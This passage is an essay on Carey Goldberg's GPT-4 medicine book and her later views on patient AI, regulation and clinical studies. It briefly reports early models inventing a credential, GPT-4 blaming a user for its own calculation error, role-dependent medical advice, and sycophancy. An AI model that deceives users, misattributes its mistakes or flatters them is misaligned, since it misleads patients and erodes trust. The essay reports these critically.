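John Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum, all answered there by verified physicians, and put the same questions to ChatGPT. Health professionals compared each pair of answers without being told who had written which, with three evaluations per question. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 78.6 percent of the time. They rated 45.1 percent of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6 percent of the physicians', which is the source of the "ten times" figure.

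ChatGPT's answers were also about four times as long, averaging 211 words to the physicians' 52. Goldberg saw at once that this mattered, remarking that GPT-4 can write five paragraphs in ten seconds. A volunteer typing a quick reply to a stranger on Reddit has less time to be kind, and knows less about the person, than a doctor writing to a regular patient. The study also didn't measure how the people who posted the questions felt about the answers, or what happened to their health. It is decent evidence that ChatGPT could write a considerate message, but much weaker evidence that it had a better bedside manner than doctors in general.

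Kohane had raised another objection with Lee while they were writing. He said that some of the most popular doctors are popular because they are empathetic, and aren't necessarily the best doctors.

These results date from 2022 and 2023, and the models tested have long since been replaced. They are a fair guide to what Goldberg had reason to believe when the book came out.

### Whose book was it?

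The authors' note states that Harvard Medical School, Microsoft and OpenAI had no editorial control, and at Countway Goldberg said the same about Microsoft. No evidence contradicts this, but the companies had other ways to influence the book.

Lee was a Microsoft vice president and wrote that his assignment to study the system came "from both companies". Altman explained in his foreword that he and Scott had chosen who would get early access. Scott also contributed, and the cover carries praise from Microsoft cofounder Bill Gates. When Lee described software for writing clinical notes, he discussed a product from Nuance, which Microsoft had bought in 2021, but he disclosed that Microsoft saw a business opportunity there and mentioned Google and dozens of startups as competitors.

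At Countway, Lee said that Microsoft's public relations staff had hated the project and that he worried the book would look like "sales for Microsoft technologies". He brought in "a real journalist" partly for that reason and partly because he and Kohane doubted their own writing. So Goldberg's reputation was useful to the project. An outside reporter investigating GPT-4 would have wanted critics who had used it and had no ties to Microsoft or OpenAI, and in late 2022 there were very few.

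The book includes plenty of unflattering material about the AI. When Lee asked Davinci-3 how it knew so much about a diabetes drug, it said it had a master's degree in public health. When he challenged this, it replied that it was "Just messing around, trying to sound impressive". GPT-4 miscalculated a correlation as 0.88 and suggested that Kohane, who had the correct figure of 0.97, might have made the mistake. Lee wrote that he mostly used the first answer he got instead of picking the best of several, and the authors said they shortened answers but never otherwise altered them.

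This makes the book fairly trustworthy about what GPT-4 wrote, but less so about how often GPT-4 was right. For example, Lee reported that it answered more than 90 percent of questions from the US medical licensing exam correctly "in our testing", but he did not say how many questions he used or how he ran the test.

### What reviewers thought

The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted that exam result in April 2023, in a very short notice that recommended the book "especially for the skeptics."

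Dave deBronkart, a cancer survivor who campaigns for patients as e-Patient Dave, called it the "best book by far on AI in healthcare" that October. He was most taken with the idea of help for people who can't see a doctor at all, and he wrote that the book had finally got him to try ChatGPT for a task of his own, outlining a speech. This was a success for Goldberg, who wanted to reach patients. But deBronkart had worked with her on an obituary at WBUR, and because he was just starting to use the technology, he was better able to judge whether the book was persuasive than whether it was accurate.

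In *Book Review*, written for the health technology site HIStalk, Tyler Smith (2023) liked the hope that AI could relieve doctors of typing. Smith runs a health data company and had spent years installing the electronic record systems that created much of that typing. He complained that the authors had not been bold enough, and wanted a more radical picture of the future, in which AI changes how people live and therefore what makes them ill.

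Greenspun was the most critical of the four, though he recommended the book and disclosed his friendship with two of its authors. Besides the argument about costs, he objected to Goldberg's remark about which humans should be in the loop. He read it as assuming that public health officials make the best decisions, and thought the pandemic had shown otherwise. His claim that a computer program would be free of officials' groupthink is hard to accept, since GPT-4 learned from text that people wrote. But he had found a gap in Goldberg's argument. She had explained why patients shouldn't be left alone with GPT-4, but not whom they should trust if they had already lost faith in the experts.

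## Patients, risk and regulation: her arguments since 2023

### A nuclear agency for AI

Near the end of the spring 2023 event at Countway Library, someone watching online asked about the idea that AI will end the world. As he read out the question, the moderator mentioned that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, had just left Google. Goldberg passed the question to Lee, who said that GPT-4 would "absolutely not" cause human extinction, and she added, "Sleep easy." Lee did think it unclear whether the world would be safe if everyone had "ultimate technological power".

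When Kohane asked for her own reaction, she was more serious and said she wanted international governmental bodies to take the problem on "yesterday". Altman's suggestion of an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency was the best she had heard, and it seemed to her "like a no brainer."

Goldberg said that the International Atomic Energy Agency regulates nuclear power, but it is national authorities that license the plants. The agency's inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, which they can do because the material is physical and measurable. AI would be harder to inspect. A trained language model is a file that can be copied, so inspectors would probably have to watch data centers instead. Altman also ran one of the companies that such an agency would most need to inspect, and he had written the foreword to Goldberg's book. His suggestion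 may still be good, but if a drug company proposed its own regulator, a health reporter would normally point that out.

Goldberg did not discuss extinction further in her two long podcast conversations with Lee and Kohane in 2025. At Countway she had said that AI was frightening many people, and that she and her co-authors chose medicine partly because it was probably the field where AI could most obviously do good. Since then, most of her arguments about risk have concerned patients, and she has worried at least as much about patients going without AI as about AI misleading them.

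### Writing for Kohane's journal

Goldberg wrote a column about patient AI, meaning patients' own use of AI tools for their health, in the first issue of NEJM AI. The journal covers AI in medicine and comes from the publisher of The New England Journal of Medicine. Kohane is its editor in chief. Dave deBronkart, writing as e-Patient Dave (2024), recounted in *Exploring* that Goldberg imagined a hospital modern enough to invite its patients to use AI and give them ideas for using it. She took the ideas from real patients.

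One was Hugo Campos, who has hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a potentially fatal thickening of the heart muscle. He discussed the pros and cons of two blood pressure drugs at length with GPT-4 and Claude, a rival model from Anthropic. Goldberg wrote that a doctor probably would not have had time for such a detailed analysis. When deBronkart asked Campos about hallucinations, he laughed and replied, "I don't ask it for answers – I use it to help me think."

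That is a good reply, but it works best for people like Campos, who know enough to have a decent chance of noticing a bad answer. One of his prompts asked for a comparison of the "inotropic and chronotropic effects" of the two drugs, meaning their effects on the force and rate of the heartbeat.

The other patient was a friend of deBronkart's known as DJ, whose blood pressure was unstable and who wanted a monitor he could wear all day. Goldberg reported that DJ used AI to make the case for one and persuaded his doctor. deBronkart published DJ's prompt to GPT-4, in which DJ wrote as if he were a clinician and called himself "my patient". He mentioned the monitor only in passing, and asked which drugs to add or change, and how to time the doses, to bring his average pressure down to 120/80. He was 75 and had fallen three times because his blood pressure dropped when he stood up. The falls had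 stopped on a weaker dose of his medication, so lowering his pressure further might have brought them back. But DJ checked every reference and took a printed copy of the answer to his next appointment, where someone could point out that risk.

Goldberg's next article for the journal, *To Do No Harm — and the Most Good — with AI in Health Care*, came out of an October 2023 meeting on medical AI policy. Kohane had gathered fewer than 150 people at a hotel in Maine, as Harvard Medical School's *Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare* describes. NEJM AI and Nature Medicine both published the paper on February 22, 2024. Goldberg was the first of many authors, so it does not represent her views alone, but one of the meeting's six questions, about AI as a third party to the relationship between patient and doctor, came close to the "new triad" of her book chapter.

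The participants agreed that adopting medical AI would be difficult but that failing to adopt it might be riskier, according to Harvard Medical School's *Thought leaders, patient advocates develop guidelines for ethical use of AI*. This comparison is useful because people often count only the harms of new technology. But judging any particular tool still requires an estimate of how many errors it would prevent and how many it would cause. Another of the six questions was whether consumers should have access to medical advice from AI, which ChatGPT had already been giving them for eleven months.

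In her April 2024 column *When Patients Take AI into Their Own Hands*, Goldberg observed that patients were already using AI for diagnosis and other purposes while the medical profession hesitated. According to This Week Health's *Patient Portal*, she wanted this do-it-yourself medicine not just monitored but made part of doctors' formal advice, so that patients would use AI safely and well.

Campos has since put more weight on independence. His commentary *Critical AI Health Literacy as Liberation Technology* presents patients' own AI as valuable partly because hospital policy doesn't constrain it, so they can ask questions an institution might discourage. Goldberg's proposal would probably suit a patient who trusts the clinic and wants help using a chatbot, but it offers less to one who turned to the chatbot because its clinicians had stopped listening.

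Goldberg tackled regulation most directly in *Managing Patient Use of Generative Health AI*, which NEJM AI published in December 2024. Her coauthor, David Blumenthal, is a physician who led the federal government's work on health information technology under President Obama. They argued that the US Constitution limits how far the government can regulate patients' use of AI, and made proposals for both private and public bodies.

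The First Amendment is an obstacle to regulation because it protects a great deal of bad health advice in books and on websites. Courts have not settled how far it protects the output of a language model. Private organizations can test chatbots, publish ratings and teach patients without restricting anyone's speech, but they can't force a dangerous product off the market or make a company hand over its records of what went wrong.

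### Two years after the book

In Microsoft Research's *Coauthor roundtable*, a podcast episode released on May 15, 2025, Lee invited Goldberg to "vent" about how little had happened for patients. She called this "by far the most frustrating thing" since the book. Half the planet has no health care, she said, but most people have phones, so AI could connect them to the world's medical knowledge. She had hoped for more visible efforts to help patients get the most from their care.

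Goldberg had also come to see a weakness in her best examples. She said that deBronkart was fabulous but "not a typical patient", and that he could show what was possible without proving that other patients would do the same. The same is true of Campos and DJ.

Kohane partly disagreed with her about the slow progress. He said that people with a health problem now used AI routinely, often because medicine was failing them. Even young doctors training at Massachusetts General could not find a primary care doctor in Boston, he said, and someone with a rash and a six-month wait would naturally send a chatbot a photograph. Goldberg agreed. She said good consumer products were lacking, especially one that would let patients enter their whole medical record without worrying about privacy and then question the AI as if it were a specialist. As far as she could tell, nobody offered this.

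She also worried that AI was probably making health care less equal, because the people using it were better off and better connected. Kohane replied with the example of Harvard professors who pay at least $5,000 to $10,000 a year for a private doctor, an inequality unrelated to AI. Neither had figures on who was using chatbots. Goldberg's guess was reasonable for 2025, but people who can't get an appointment have the strongest reason to try a free chatbot.

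She also complained about the lack of figures, telling Microsoft Research that she knew of no academic or other large effort to track how the population was using AI for health and what good and harm came of it. She raised this again later in 2025, in the final episode of Microsoft Research's *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*. An interviewer had put Microsoft's medical queries at 50 million a day, and she was surprised to hear so few stories of AI helping people or giving them bad suggestions. Kohane told her to write the book herself. She answered, "Write a book, maybe," and wondered what institution would collect the stories.

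A book of stories would not fill the gap, because a patient whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never connect the advice with what happened later. Kohane had a more systematic idea. His MedLog would record the exact version of the AI, the data it had and the context for each decision, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Goldberg thought this sounded great. MedLog would suit hospitals, which control their own systems, but when someone types symptoms into a phone at home, only the chatbot's company has a log.

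Goldberg was impatient with hospitals too. It drove her "crazy" that individual doctors were using AI because they knew it improved care, while their institutions would not make it the norm. When Lee and Kohane discussed productivity, she objected that there was also "a moral imperative to improve the care". Hospitals have a better reason for delay than she allowed. A doctor who consults a chatbot takes responsibility for one patient, but a hospital that tells every doctor to use one will repeat any systematic error thousands of times.

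She was less consistent in some of her judgments of the evidence. In May she said that it "doesn't seem right" to deny that AI note-taking saves doctors time, although controlled trials had found no time savings. Several doctors had told her that it did, and she had watched one test two products on a patient who talked for half an hour, partly about vacations. In the later episode she offered a "reality check" and said she knew of no sign that AI was making physicians more efficient. She also doubted that AI could do much to get people to eat better, sleep better, exercise or stop smoking, though her book chapter had included a section on better wellness.

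Lee asked Goldberg whether she brought information from ChatGPT to her own doctor. "I haven't needed to yet," she said, "but I certainly would."

### Rules and consent

In May, Lee said he thought regulation was the part of the book they had struggled with most. Goldberg said, "We totally punted to the AI," meaning they had let GPT-4 do much of the thinking. She added that they were hardly alone, because the United States still had no standing regulation of AI in medicine "at all".

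That was an overstatement. The Food and Drug Administration regulates a lot of medical AI as devices, and by then it had authorized about a thousand, many of them for reading scans. But general chatbots, which Goldberg cared about most, largely fell outside its rules, even though patients asked them about everything from rashes to cancer.

She argued that rules would help the medical AI industry. As an example, she cited a story popular in the Boston biotech business that the city of Cambridge's early rules on matters such as laboratory waste disposal made biotech's enormous growth possible. Without regulation, she said, medical AI could not grow in a way "worthy of having".

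This argument has some merit. Cambridge passed an ordinance on genetic engineering experiments in 1977, after a loud public dispute, and companies that came later knew what the city would allow. But Cambridge also had Harvard and M.I.T., and we can't tell from one successful city how much the rules contributed. The city was also regulating experiments in particular buildings, which is easier than regulating answers to any medical question someone might ask.

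Kohane replied that "execution is everything, even in regulation." European guests at his Maine conference had thanked him because at home they heard only about risk. He feared rules that lock in the present, and he recalled the book's warning that premature regulation might focus on the wrong thing. He hoped that hospitals and medical specialists would use the lull to say what rules they needed, but he had seen no evidence that they were. Goldberg accepted much of this and strengthened his case by noting that a rule that makes sense today might not in six months. "So, what do you do about that?" she asked. Nobody had a full answer, but rules about reporting harms would probably stay useful longer than rules about how a model must work.

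On informed consent, Goldberg agreed completely with the bioethicist Vardit Ravitsky, who asked in a clip Lee played why people demanded special consent for AI when human error in medicine was so common. "Don't want it. Don't need it. Nope," Goldberg said of special consent.

Signing a form each time software checked a prescription would indeed be tiresome, and patients don't consent separately to most of the tools their doctors use. But earlier in the same conversation Kohane had described an experiment that weakens her argument. He and his colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a boy who was short, though not abnormally so, and whose growth hormone was at the low end. When they told GPT-4 that it was a pediatric endocrinologist, it recommended growth hormone. When they told it in a separate session that it worked for the insurer, it recommended against the treatment, and Kohane considered its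 scientific reasons better. The treatment costs tens of thousands of dollars a year. The boy's parents might not need a consent form, but they would surely want to know who had instructed the AI.

After Kohane warned that hospitals short of money would want AI that favored profitable procedures, Goldberg asked Lee whether the big AI companies were watching their models for such harms. Lee replied that evaluation had not become much deeper in two years, without saying that they were.

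She also volunteered that the book had "totally missed" models that work with images and other kinds of data as well as text. That was a large omission for a book on medicine, since much diagnosis depends on scans, slides and the look of a patient's skin. Lee said the book had also missed sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The early GPT-4 had been more likely to argue. Goldberg suggested testing whether sycophancy might help, because much of health care consists of persuading patients to do what is good for them. But a sycophantic model is at least as likely to tell patients that what they already want to do is fine.

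### ChatGPT Health and two studies

Goldberg waited only a short time for a tool that could read medical records. In January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which uses patients' records to help them understand their care. TechTarget reported that it was the first of three such chatbots from major technology companies that month. At the end of 2025, an analyst at the research firm Forrester had predicted that at least one would appear in the coming year, and had considered the prediction bold.

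The product resembles the one she described, except on privacy. US medical privacy law binds doctors, hospitals and insurers, but generally stops protecting a record once the patient gives it to a consumer app. An opinion article in Alberta Doctors' Digest praised ChatGPT Health for translating discharge instructions into a patient's own language, a use Goldberg had guessed was already happening quietly. The article also warned that no law required safety controls or tracking of harms after release, and that the product fell outside the Food and Drug Administration's authority.

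OpenAI also reported that month that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health, a figure that appears in Columbia University's *Paging ‘Dr. ChatGPT’*. It supports Kohane's view in the 2025 argument, that people were already using AI routinely, more than Goldberg's. But the figure counts users and doesn't measure whether their health improved.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026), a randomized study in Nature Medicine, gives reason for doubt. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever source they liked, most often a search engine. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People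 using the same models named one less than 34.5 percent of the time, and chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance or staying home, less than 44.2 percent of the time. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

This is hard to reconcile with Goldberg's remark in 2025 that going back and forth with GPT-4 was "miles better" than searching Google. She based the remark on experiences she had witnessed, and the people she knew may well have been better at using it. The participants were healthy people acting out a script, so they lacked a sick person's motivation and knowledge of their own body. The models are now old, but their medical knowledge was already good. People left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several, and more medical knowledge will not necessarily fix those problems, though a model that asks better questions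 might.

Goldberg had heard of a similar gap among doctors. In a clip on the podcast, the AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck recalled a study in which doctors alone were right about 75 percent of the time, ChatGPT alone 90 percent, and doctors using ChatGPT only 80 percent. Goldberg said she would want to know more about the study's conditions. Bubeck's explanation was that doctors shouldn't have to type prompts, and that the AI should run in the background and alert them when needed.

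Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, had already tried something like this with OpenAI. Its tool, AI Consult, checked clinicians' notes and decisions during a visit and interrupted only when it found a possible problem. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with AI Consult.

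The study is relevant to Goldberg's disappointment, in the later podcast, that AI was still seeing little use among the half of humanity without decent health care. It was a large test in a country with few doctors. But its patients had reached a clinic, where a trained person made the decisions, so it can't show what would happen to someone with a phone and no clinic. OpenAI helped run the study of its own technology. The reviewers worked from written records, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Patients whose clinicians had AI Consult were not significantly more likely to say afterward that they felt better.
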